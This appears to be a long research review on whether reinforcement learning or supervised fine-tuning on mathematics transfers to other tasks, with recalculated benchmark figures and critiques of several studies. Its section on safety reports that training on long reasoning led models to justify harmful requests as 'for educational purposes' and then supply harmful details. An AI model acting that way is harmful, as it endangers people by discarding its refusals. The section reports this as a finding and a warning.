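Mathematics is often used for training with verifiable rewards because many of its questions have short answers that a program can check. Most questions people ask chatbots are not about mathematics, so the value of this training depends partly on how it affects performance in other domains. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared SFT and RL and found that RL transferred much better, similar to what Chu and colleagues had found in games. Hou and colleagues and Ren and colleagues later got SFT to transfer well with more data or longer training. In all of this work, scores also depend on whether a model finishes its answer and writes it in a format the scoring program can read, which has little to do with mathematics.

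### An audit of released models

Huan and colleagues evaluated more than 20 open reasoning-tuned models on four mathematics benchmarks and eight others. Four of those eight also require reasoning, in programming (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), planning (ACPBench) and medicine (HeadQA). The other four, which the team calls non-reasoning tasks, test answering questions about a passage (CoQA), using common sense about time (MC-TACO), following precise instructions (IFEval) and detecting made-up information (HaluEval).

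To summarize the results, the team defined a Transferability Index. Suppose a group contains $n$ benchmarks, and a model scores $s_i$ on the $i$-th of them before training and $t_i$ afterward. The average relative gain $G$ and the index are

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{t_i}{s_i}-1\right),\qquad \mathrm{TI}_{\text{group}}=100\times\frac{G_{\text{group}}}{G_{\text{math}}}.$$

An index of 50 means the relative gain in that group was half the gain in mathematics. A negative index means the model improved at mathematics but got worse at the other tasks.

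On the non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT models in the comparison had a negative index, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. However, seven of the nine SFT models started from a chat model that already followed instructions well, so they had more of that ability to lose than the RL models, which all started from base models. OpenThinker2-7B, an SFT model, fell from 80.0 to 47.7 on IFEval, while SimpleRL-7B, an RL model, rose from 47.4 to 48.4. The two models ended up following instructions about equally well, although the first result counts as severe forgetting and the second as slight transfer.

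The index also exaggerates changes in very low scores. After RL on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B went from 0.2 to 0.7 on CoQA, from 62.6 to 60.3 on MC-TACO, from 33.1 to 36.0 on IFEval and from 2.9 to 1.8 on HaluEval. Its average on the four tasks stayed at 24.7, but its index is 76.1 because the half-point rise on CoQA counts as a gain of 250 percent.

### The same questions for SFT and RL

The controlled experiment is better evidence because SFT and RL both started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used the same 47,000 mathematics questions. SFT used only solutions with correct answers, written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One SFT model was trained on solutions from Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, in which it explores the problem at length before answering, and another on solutions from its ordinary mode. RL used GRPO with 16 rollouts per question, no KL penalty, and a reward for correct final answers.

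| Test | Base | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
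| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL improved every score in the table. The paper prints an RL average of 60.0 for the four reasoning tasks outside mathematics, but the four scores average 51.0. The SFT model with thinking averages 45.3 on these tasks, so RL leads it by 5.7 points instead of 14.7. More than four-fifths of the smaller lead comes from LiveCodeBench.

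The index for RL on the non-reasoning tasks shows how much one benchmark can contribute. The relative gains on CoQA, MC-TACO, IFEval and HaluEval were 182, 9.3, 1.2 and 14.0 percent, and the average gain in mathematics was 175.9 percent, so

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{non}}=100\times\frac{(1.820+0.093+0.012+0.140)/4}{1.759}\approx 29.3.$$

About 88 percent of this comes from CoQA, on which the base model scored only 10.0. Without CoQA, the index would be 4.6.

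For the other reasoning tasks, the paper reports indices of 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT with thinking. Recalculating them from the scores in the table and the two remaining mathematics tests gives 83.9 and 85.7, so RL has no lead on this measure. SFT without thinking has the highest index, 741.5, because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was tiny for this model. A model can therefore raise its index by learning less mathematics, so the actual scores are a better guide.

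The RL and SFT models differ most on the non-reasoning tasks, where the RL model averages 53.2 and the two SFT models average 21.1 and 29.0. Huan and colleagues interpret the SFT results as forgetting. SFT on a broader set of 232,000 examples, which also covered subjects such as chemistry and business, did not prevent the drop. The same base model scored 31.7 on IFEval after this training, while an existing RL model trained on the same questions scored 72.0.

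### Lost abilities and unreadable answers

HaluEval asks whether a text contains made-up information, so guessing should be right about half the time. A score of 2.3 is too low to reflect ignorance. It probably means that the model rarely gave an answer the scoring program accepted. A benchmark score combines two quantities:

$$\text{score}=\text{share of answers that are readable}\times\text{accuracy on the readable answers}.$$

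Forgetting lowers the second factor, but a change in the form of the answer can lower the first without any loss of knowledge.

The audit contains good evidence that this happened. Huan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B, the released chat model, with its thinking mode on and off. The parameters are the same in both modes:

| Test | Thinking off | Thinking on | SFT model with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
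| CoQA | 44.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| IFEval | 90.5 | 42.9 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval | 70.7 | 5.5 | 2.3 |

The released model cannot have forgotten how to follow instructions, since it follows them very well with thinking off. With thinking on, its scores resemble those of the SFT model, which is said to have forgotten. One of the paper's examples suggests how thinking could lower the scores. The prompt asks for a resignation email and requires the response to begin by repeating the request. The SFT model begins with its reasoning instead, which breaks the rule if the scorer counts that text. It then repeats itself for thousands of tokens and never writes the email.

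Some of the loss is probably still real. A model that never stops thinking is useless to someone who wants an email, even if it can write one. The SFT model without thinking also scored just as badly on IFEval and HaluEval, though its training examples contained no thinking text. It may have written a worked solution where the scorer expected yes or no, but that is a guess. A count of the unreadable answers would largely settle how much of the loss is real, but the paper does not report one.

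### How far each method moves the model

Huan and colleagues looked for the cause of the supposed forgetting inside the models. They gave each model the same prompts before and after training and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They reduced these to two dimensions with principal component analysis and measured how far the average position had moved:

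| Tasks | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.2 | 21.4 | 8.5 |
| Other reasoning | 6.7 | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| Non-reasoning | 38.2 | 113.7 | 36.9 |

RL moved the model least in every row, but larger moves did not always come with larger losses. On non-reasoning tasks, RL and SFT with thinking moved the model almost equally far, yet RL averaged 53.2 and SFT with thinking averaged 21.1. SFT without thinking moved it three times as far as SFT with thinking but scored higher, at 29.0.

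The difference is clearer in the output probabilities. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT without thinking. On MATH500, the figures were 0.084 and 0.372. When a trained model wrote a token, that token's rank among the possible next tokens differed from its rank in the base model by an average of 0.98 places for RL and 10.6 for SFT without thinking.

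This is roughly what one would expect, since RL trained on the policy's own responses and SFT trained on a different model's. As in *Sparse but Critical*, the policy stayed close to its starting model even without a KL penalty. On one algebra problem, 15 tokens changed rank after RL and 390 after SFT with thinking, but the SFT response was also much longer, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference. None of these measurements can show whether a model has lost an ability or only changed how it answers.

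### Equal numbers of responses

RL also used far more responses than SFT. It ran for 140 steps with 512 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 1.1 million rollouts. SFT used one solution for each of its 47,000 questions and made one and a half passes through them.

Hou and colleagues followed the same general design but matched the amounts of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics questions. RL raised the model's average from 42.7 to 50.9 on five mathematics benchmarks and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve general reasoning benchmarks. For SFT, they sampled solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B and from the policy they had just trained with RL.

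Their first SFT sets had one correct rollout per question, or about 15,000 in total. They then matched the RL run in three ways. A set of about 10,000 covered only the questions that RL had solved at least once. A set of about 39,000 had as many correct rollouts for each question as RL had produced. The largest set, of about 138,000, matched the total number of rollouts, including wrong ones. The table gives the general reasoning averages for the sets of 15,000 and 138,000:

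| Source of SFT data | About 15,000 rollouts | About 138,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained policy only | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained policy, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| 70% RL-trained policy, 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | Below 44.4 |
| 50% from each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 10% RL-trained policy, 90% Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-14B only | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With equal numbers of rollouts, SFT on the RL policy's responses matched RL. The paper claims that the best mixture generalizes better than RL, but the evidence is weak. The mixture's average was 0.6 points higher than RL's, and each average has a standard error of about 0.4, which does not include variation between training runs. In a repeat with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

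The exact proportions also mean little. The best mixture was 70/30 for the small sets, 90/10 for the large ones and 50/50 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Among the small sets, the score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, fell from 47.8 to 28.2 and then rose to 52.9 as the Qwen3-14B share increased from 30 to 50 to 70 percent, a pattern that the mixture itself is unlikely to have caused.

The largest set worked surprisingly well, given that 71 percent of its rollouts end in a wrong answer. The team suggests this is because most of the steps before the wrong answer are sound. Two language models rated the intermediate reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91 and 82 percent of sampled cases, respectively. Replacing about 10,000 wrong rollouts with new correct ones only changed the average from 43.7 to 43.4. Extra computation does not explain the benefit, since three passes over the 39,000 correct rollouts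 used nearly as much and scored lower. The number of examples does not fully explain the results either, since the set of 10,000 did better on general reasoning than the set of 15,000. The additional questions may have been too hard for the model to learn from.

These experiments remove an unfairness in the usual comparison, but they do not show that a developer can skip RL. The best large set took 90 percent of its data from a policy trained with RL. With the same number of rollouts from Qwen3-14B alone, the average was only 2.9 points above the base model's. SFT can copy a policy trained with RL, as Lin and colleagues' card-game results also suggest, but a developer would still have to run RL, then sample from the resulting policy and train a second time. The case for skipping RL is stronger for Qwen3-8B-Base, where training on data from Qwen3-14B alone reached 39.7.

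### Nine percent on a test with ten options

The general reasoning averages may also overstate the gain from training. Before RL on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question, which is about as well as it would have done by guessing. After RL, Hou and colleagues measured 45.7. However, the Qwen team's technical report lists a score of 45.0 for the same base model, using a prompt with five solved examples.

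The two figures for the base model are not strictly comparable, because the solved examples may help a model reason as well as show it how to answer. But format alone could have a large effect. If only 20 percent of the base model's answers were readable and 46 percent of those were correct, it would score 9.2. Making every answer readable would then raise the score to 46 without any improvement in reasoning.

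Most of the apparent transfer comes from benchmarks where the base model had suspiciously low scores:

| Benchmark | Base | RL | SFT on about 15,000 from Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 9.2 | 45.7 | 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro+ (a variant) | 21.0 | 31.8 | 0.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 10.9 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| ACPBench | 23.3 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| Average of the other eight | 42.6 | 44.3 | 41.2 |

The first four rows account for 88 percent of RL's total gain across the twelve benchmarks. RL raised scores on the other eight by an average of 1.7 points.

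The same problem affects the comparison with SFT. The SFT model scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, far below chance, so most of its answers were probably unfinished or in the wrong format. The model was trained to put its final answer inside a LaTeX box, and a scorer that looks for a different phrase would miss it. The two versions of MMLU-Pro account for about 72 percent of the RL model's lead over the SFT model. Without them, the average lead falls from about 9 points to 3.

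More SFT data may therefore have helped largely by teaching the model to finish reliably. At 15,000 rollouts, SFT on the RL policy's own responses trailed RL by 5 points, and about three-quarters of that gap came from the same two benchmarks. Hou and colleagues report only averages for the larger SFT sets, so it is unclear on which benchmarks the gap closed.

The test setup also affects results on other benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, Hou and colleagues measured 22.7 for Qwen2.5-7B before training and 30.3 after RL. Huan and colleagues measured 37.5 for the same base model and 29.3 for SimpleRL-7B, which was trained with RL on mathematics. The same training could therefore look like transfer in one setup and harm in the other. Results on ACPBench raise similar doubts about Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7 on its multiple-choice questions, below the 25 expected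 from guessing among the usual four options. All three kinds of training raised the score to between 65 and 70, probably in part because they taught the model to give a usable answer.

Learning to finish an answer is useful, and an RL policy that does so on unfamiliar questions has generalized in a sense. But a developer can get much of that benefit from a better prompt or a few hundred examples. To measure the transfer of reasoning, an experiment should give the base model solved examples and report how many answers the scorer could not read. (Leaked test questions can distort the mathematics scores as well, but that is a separate problem.)

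Some of RL's transfer seems to go beyond formatting. Qwen3-14B-Base already had reasonable scores on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench before training, and RL raised them by 15.1 and 10.9 points. SFT with thinking raised the GPQA-Diamond score nearly as much, so that gain is stronger evidence for transfer from mathematics than for a benefit specific to RL.

### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues offer a different explanation for why more data helps. A larger set contains more unusual ways to solve a problem, and they propose that some of these are useful outside mathematics. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each rollout and merged the labels into 138 categories, such as modular arithmetic and proof by contradiction. A few methods were very common and many were rare. Larger sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those sets used rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro.

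To test whether the training data caused this, the team trained another SFT model only on rollouts that used common methods. On MMLU-Pro, this model used rare methods 455 times and reached a correct answer in 40 of those cases, compared with 550 and 108 for the model trained on all methods. So the training data influence which methods a model tries and how well it applies them.

The effect on the score is probably small, though. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions. If the labels cover all of them and each of the 68 lost successes meant one fewer correct answer, the score would fall by about 0.6 points, compared with RL's gain of 36.5 points on this test. These counts therefore explain little of the gain, although rare methods may matter more than the labels capture.

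The paper also proves a theorem about a very small transformer that takes a single training step. Each training question has $K$ correct answers, which stand for different solution methods, and each answer has its own clue. Training prompts contain a mixture of these clues, so any of the $K$ answers is acceptable. An OOD prompt contains only one clue, so only the matching answer is correct. In the SFT data for each question, one answer is common and the others are rare.

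In this model, RL generalizes to all the methods, while SFT generalizes to those that its examples cover well. RL learns all the answers equally well, and its error on out-of-distribution prompts shrinks at least as fast as $1/K^3$. SFT does as well on any answer that makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the data for its question, but on answers that make up at most $1/K$ of the data, it is correct with probability at most one half.

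RL is easier in the theorem than in practice, because the theorem's objective counts every correct answer without sampling. In practice, a policy gets no reward for a rare method until it samples that method. The theorem's conditions concern each method's share of the data. Sampling more rollouts from the same source adds examples of rare methods but does not increase their share on average, so the theorem doesn't explain why a larger set would help. Because the shares add up to 1, few methods can meet the condition for SFT at the same time, and at most six can when $K=1{,}000$ and the logarithms are natural.

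### Longer training and better examples

Ren and colleagues used ordinary SFT throughout and varied the training length, the examples and the base model. Their main dataset has 20,480 mathematics questions with correct solutions from Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. After one pass over this data, their results roughly matched those of Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics and little gain or some loss elsewhere. When they extended training to eight passes, performance on several other tasks fell and then recovered, as described earlier.

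They also trained on three variants of the data. The one without long reasoning keeps only the final step-by-step solution from each response. Another pairs the same questions with human-written solutions, many of them short or missing steps. (The third is the Countdown data described earlier.) These are the scores for Qwen3-14B-Base after eight passes:

| Test | Base | Long reasoning | Without long reasoning | Human-written solutions |
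|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 95.1 | 82.4 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 20.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 52.8 |
| HaluEval | 54.7 | 72.8 | 70.9 | 62.7 |

The base model's 61.8 on MMLU-Pro is far above guessing, so more readable answers explain less of the improvement here than they might for Qwen2.5-7B. Training on the human-written solutions lowered most scores, including the mathematics score. Researchers who used only those solutions could easily conclude that SFT does not generalize, even though the choice of examples caused the drop.

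The scores for long reasoning are much higher than those of Huan and colleagues, who used the same base model and teacher. Their SFT model with thinking scored 42.3 on IFEval and 2.3 on HaluEval, compared with 68.9 and 72.8 here. Ren and colleagues emphasize training length, but they also tested their models differently, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per response and deleting the thinking text before scoring IFEval.

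Another of their runs helps separate the two explanations. After a single pass over the data in small batches, the model still scored 59.8 on IFEval and 75.2 on HaluEval. Its IFEval score fell by 4.4 points, compared with 26.9 for Huan and colleagues, and its HaluEval score was slightly higher than after eight passes. That run used 640 updates, compared with about 140 in the earlier SFT run, so training length may still play a part. But differences in testing probably account for much of the contrast, especially on HaluEval.

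Response lengths suggest that the same problem contributed to the early drop. Responses became much longer early in training, as the models kept exploring unproductive paths. They tended to be longest when scores were lowest, and shortened as performance recovered. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because the models learned to keep thinking before they learned when to stop. Ren and colleagues also counted phrases that signal self-checking and found more of them in correct responses as scores recovered, so the models did not simply become more concise.

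Repeating examples was surprisingly effective. With the number of updates and the batch size fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9 on GPQA-Diamond and 61.7 on AIME24, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8 and 48.0. But when Hou and colleagues held computation fixed, using fewer unique rollouts and repeating them more lowered the general reasoning average. Long thinking traces from a different model are probably harder to learn, so a model needs to see them several times. Much of Hou and colleagues' data came from a descendant of the model they were training and would have needed less repetition. If this is right, no single number of SFT passes is fair for every comparison with RL.

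More training, with the learning rate held at twice its usual value over 16 passes, eventually lowered scores on most tasks, including mathematics, and made responses longer again.

The base model also mattered. When the team trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the same data, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly and the 8- and 4-billion-parameter models improved less. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every benchmark, and its responses stayed long. The smallest models may copy the length of the examples without learning how to use it. Size is only part of the explanation, because InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but started with weaker scores, rose from 20.9 to 41.4 on GPQA-Diamond but fell from 51.1 to 46.9 on IFEval.

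Training on code improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. On AIME24, the base model scored 14.7, the code-trained model 60.3, and the mathematics-trained model 66.0. The code-trained model also scored 66.9 on LiveCodeBench. This is consistent with the Countdown result, since both datasets contain long, exploratory reasoning.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same questions, base model and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, including the two in mathematics, while results on general abilities were mixed. This reverses Huan and colleagues' result for reasoning. The comparison does not show that SFT is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation, GRPO depends heavily on how the experimenter sets the reward, and SFT had the advantage of training on a stronger model's solutions.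 Even so, RL's lead in the earlier experiment depended on details of the setup.

### The cost to safety

Training on long reasoning made the models less safe. Ren and colleagues gave the models 300 harmful requests before and after SFT, and counted a response as a failure if GPT-4.1 gave it the highest harmfulness rating. Failures increased substantially in all three base models. The increase was much smaller after training on the same questions and final solutions without the long reasoning, so mathematics itself is unlikely to be the cause.

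The base models often refused in a sentence or two. After training on long reasoning, a model might begin with a warning, justify helping as "for educational purposes," and then give the harmful details. A program that searched for such patterns found them in 67.3 percent of Qwen3-14B's responses after training with long reasoning, compared with 31.0 percent after training without it and 6.3 percent for the base model.

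The researchers suggest that the models learned to persist through obstacles and treated refusal as another one. This is plausible, but the program counts key phrases, and longer reasoning can contain more of them. The experiment compares two kinds of SFT data, so it doesn't show whether RL that produces equally long reasoning would weaken refusals in the same way. Either way, a developer who trains a model on harmless mathematics problems should retest its refusals afterward.

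## Reinforcement learning tested on harder, combined and unfamiliar problem types

When a model trained on mathematics improves at medicine, it is hard to say how different the two subjects are. With a problem generator, a program that fills a template with new numbers or shapes and computes the answer, an experimenter can decide exactly how the test problems differ from the training problems. Most experiments with generators omit SFT and measure how much of RLVR's benefit remains as that difference grows. The results show fairly consistently that the benefit carries over to somewhat harder versions of the same problem, but they conflict on whether a model trained on separate skills can combine them.

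### Three kinds of distance in OMEGA

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built 40 problem generators for subjects such as algebra, geometry and logic puzzles. They sorted the tests into three categories borrowed from Margaret Boden's work on creativity. Exploratory tests use harder versions of the training problems, compositional tests combine two skills the model learned separately, and transformative tests require a new strategy.

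| Test | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon. | Do the same for a regular 12-sided polygon. |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of 21385 and 2961. Separately, find the real roots of a cubic. | Find the greatest common divisor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$. |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. | Count the $n$-letter words that can be made from $n-1$ each of a, b and c. |

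The compositional example takes more than applying two skills in turn. The polynomials factor into $(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$ and $(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$, so the answer is $x^2+1$. This factor has no real roots, so a model that only looked for real roots would miss it. In the transformative example, going through the cases one by one is impractical for large $n$. It is easier to count all $3^n$ words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter, which gives $3^n-3$.

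The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each experiment, all from the two easiest difficulty levels. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the training levels and 53 points at the next level up. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained an average of 51 points at the training levels and 24 at the next one. Training on harder problems did not always help the model solve still harder ones. For greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3 percent even after training on levels 1 to 4.

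Gains on the compositional tests were mostly 6 points or less, and there was no gain on problems combining divisors and roots. Scores on the transformative tests mostly stayed near zero. In one case, training raised accuracy on ordinary matrix-rank problems by 56 points but lowered accuracy on matrices with a special pattern from 70 to 40 percent. The researchers suspect that RL had entrenched the standard method.

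The compositional result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model had not always learned the separate skills. RL raised accuracy from 13 to over 80 percent on polygon rotation, but only from 6 to 22 percent on a pattern-matching task. If a problem needs both skills and errors are independent, the expected score is about 18 percent. Accuracy on the combined test rose from 5 to 20 percent, close to that estimate.

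The researchers also tried replacing the training skills with others. Replacing one skill reduced the score after training to 10 or 7 percent on the same combined test, and replacing both reduced it to 2 percent. They conclude that RL helps models combine skills when the skills are closely related. This conclusion is reasonable, but each compositional test had only 20 to 50 problems, so the standard error on a score of 20 percent is between 6 and 9 points.

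The transformative category also depends on judgment about what a problem requires. In one test problem, the model must count the paths through a 10-by-10 grid with a wall across most of it. A solver who notices that every path must go around the end of the wall can quickly find the answer, 10, but the ordinary method of counting the paths to each cell in turn is also quick.

### Problems the base model never solves

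In *RL Grokking Recipe*, an overlapping team, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), built a set of programming problems called DELTA to test whether RL can teach a type of problem that the starting model never solves. Their main example comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots that carry strips of colored tape. The model writes a small program in a language the team invented. The program can remove a color from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and choose a route based on the color it finds. In the HAS family of problems, the program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

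Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each. GRPO with a reward only for fully correct programs failed, as expected when every rollout earns zero. The team then rewarded the share of test cases each program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and leveled off, with almost no fully correct programs. They continued training from that point with the all-or-nothing reward. The model's success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent. The researchers call this jump grokking, a term for generalization that appears suddenly after long training. A 14-billion-parameter model from another family showed the same pattern.

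The result shows that RL can teach a model to solve problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. It is less clear that RL discovered solutions the model could never have produced before. If all 128 attempts failed on each of the 100 test problems, the true success rate could still have been as high as about 0.02 percent. Each training step used 768 rollouts, so even a rate of 0.01 percent would produce a correct program about once every 13 steps. RL may have found a very rare solution and made it common, which is still useful to someone who would otherwise never see it. The 100 test problems also came from the same family as the training problems, so this part of the study measures learning more than transfer to new types of problem.

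Training on a sequence of easier problems could replace the partial reward, but only if they were the right problems. After training on basic problems, one group of models was trained to match color patterns and another to treat colors as binary digits, two tasks of about equal difficulty. The models trained on patterns went on to master HAS, while those trained on binary digits continued to score low. On PREPEND, a harder family of problems, the partial reward did not help at all.

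### Combining parts of a simulation

DELTA also repeats OMEGA's three kinds of test in a different setting. The model writes a program to simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon and must give the ball's exact position at a given time. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 6,000 easy problems from six families, including ones with a rotating container, a moving container or gravity.

| Test | Fully correct programs after RL |
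|---|---|
| New problems at the training level | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Below 10% |
| Two features combined | 60–70% |
| Special periodic paths | Near 0% |

Performance fell as problems got harder, as it did in OMEGA. Unlike in OMEGA, the model succeeded on combined problems after RL, having solved almost none of them before. Sun, Cao and colleagues attribute this difference to the structure of programming tasks. A programmer can add gravity to a simulation with a moving container by merging two pieces of code, while finding the common divisor of two polynomials takes a new idea.

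This explanation is plausible, but other differences could matter as much. The bouncing-ball model had learned its separate skills well, while OMEGA's pattern-matching score was only 22 percent after training. The bouncing-ball model was also newer and trained on six times as many problems, from six families instead of two.

The failure on periodic paths is harder to interpret. The researchers say these problems require the model to discover new regularities, but a correct simulation should reproduce a repeating path even if the model doesn't recognize that it repeats. The model also had to give positions at a series of times, so the changed question format or accumulated numerical errors could have contributed to the failure.

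### Training on combinations

OMEGA and DELTA's bouncing-ball experiment trained models only on separate skills, but *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included combinations in training. Its problems use functions that transform strings of text. If $f$ doubles every letter and $g$ reverses the string, then $f(\text{ab})=\text{aabb}$ and $g(f(\text{ab}))=\text{bbaa}$. The model learned individual functions through next-token training before the team applied RL.

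In a blog version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues report that RL on single functions made the model very good at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. RL on simple combinations did, and the skill extended to new combinations and to chains of more than two functions. It also transferred to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. A co-author posted a training set covering levels 1 and 2 and a test set covering level 8 on Hugging Face.

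*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Its problems chain several calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. RL on chains of three to five parts helped considerably if the earlier SFT data had included two-part chains, but not if the data had covered only the separate calculations. In this setting, RL could extend a model's ability to combine skills but could not create that ability.

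The difficulty of the first RL problems may explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues included simple combinations in RL, while *Select and Improve* started with problems of at least three parts. A model that gets each part right half the time would complete a five-part chain about 3 percent of the time, and if it had never seen a chain, it might not pass results from one part to the next. RL would then have almost no correct answers to reward. An RL run that began with two-part chains would test this.

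| Experiment | Training before RL | RL problems | Result on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMEGA | General instruction model | Separate skills | Mostly little gain |
| DELTA, bouncing balls | General instruction model | Separate skills | From near 0 to 60–70% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Single functions | No ability to combine |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Simple combinations | Success, including on longer chains |
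| *Select and Improve* | Single calculations | Chains of 3–5 parts | No gain |
| *Select and Improve* | Includes two-part chains | Chains of 3–5 parts | Substantial gain |

DELTA's bouncing-ball problems are the clear exception to the rule that a model needs to practice combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports the rule. It found that RL on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills less reliably improved performance on combined tasks.

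*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the same idea to existing problem sets by joining pairs of problems so that the answer to one became an input to the other. The researchers then tested models on chains of three problems. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69 percent after this training, compared with 40 percent after RL on the original problems. Three larger models gained 10 to 27 points.

These gains may reflect higher accuracy on each problem rather than a new ability to combine problems. If errors are independent, a model that solves each problem with probability $p$ completes a chain of three with probability $p^3$. The smallest model's two scores then correspond to $p=0.74$ and $p=0.89$, and that increase alone could account for the whole difference. Reporting accuracy on each problem as well would show whether the model had become better at solving individual problems or at passing answers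 from one problem to the next.

The shape of a combination matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the number game Countdown. They drew each solution as a tree showing which operations depend on which others. After RL, the model handled more numbers than in training and produced tree shapes it had not seen. It learned balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and still struggled when most of the calculation was on the right, as in $a-(b\div(c+d))$. This may be because a model writing from left to right must commit to $a$ before working out the rest.

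### Controlling what the model saw before RL

All these explanations involve what the model could do before RL, which is hard to know for models trained on huge amounts of text. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch. Each had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty, and the same calculation could appear in different stories, such as one about zoo animals or one about schoolteachers. The team counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

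In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL on any range of difficulty made the model more reliable on those problems but did not increase the share it could solve within 128 attempts. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations did increase that share by up to 42 points on harder problems, including those with 15 to 20 operations. The base model occasionally solved problems in the 11-to-14 range, which the researchers call its edge of competence, so RL had successes to reinforce. RL on much easier or much harder problems did not bring the same gains.

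Another experiment varied how often one story setting appeared in pretraining, always in simple two-operation problems. RL then trained the model on harder problems in both this setting and a familiar one. RL failed to teach the rare setting when it made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, but worked well at 1 percent. The researchers describe 1 percent as sparse exposure. If they measured it in tokens, that is about 100 million tokens of very simple problems, so the result does not show that a handful of examples is enough.

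Between pretraining and RL, some developers add mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on data closer to the RL problems. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed computing budget between mid-training and RL, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. Mostly mid-training with a little RL gave the best single-attempt accuracy on those problems. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, a little mid-training and a lot of RL did best, and a combination of the two beat RL alone by 10.8 percent. The budgets may not have been quite equal. The team estimated the cost of RL in token equivalents as

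$$T_{\mathrm{RL}}\approx\tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L,$$

with $N$ prompts, $r=6$ rollouts per prompt and $L=2{,}048$ tokens. If each of the 100 steps in the RL-only run used 1,024 prompts, that run cost about 2.1 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for mid-training alone.

### How reward, curriculum and base ability fit together

The idea of an edge of competence explains many of the disagreements. DELTA's HAS problems were beyond that edge when the reward required complete success, but the partial reward made them learnable. The chains in *Select and Improve* may also have been beyond it until SFT supplied shorter ones. RL can therefore make existing abilities only more reliable on familiar mathematics, as some studies find, and still produce larger gains on problems the model rarely solves, as others find.

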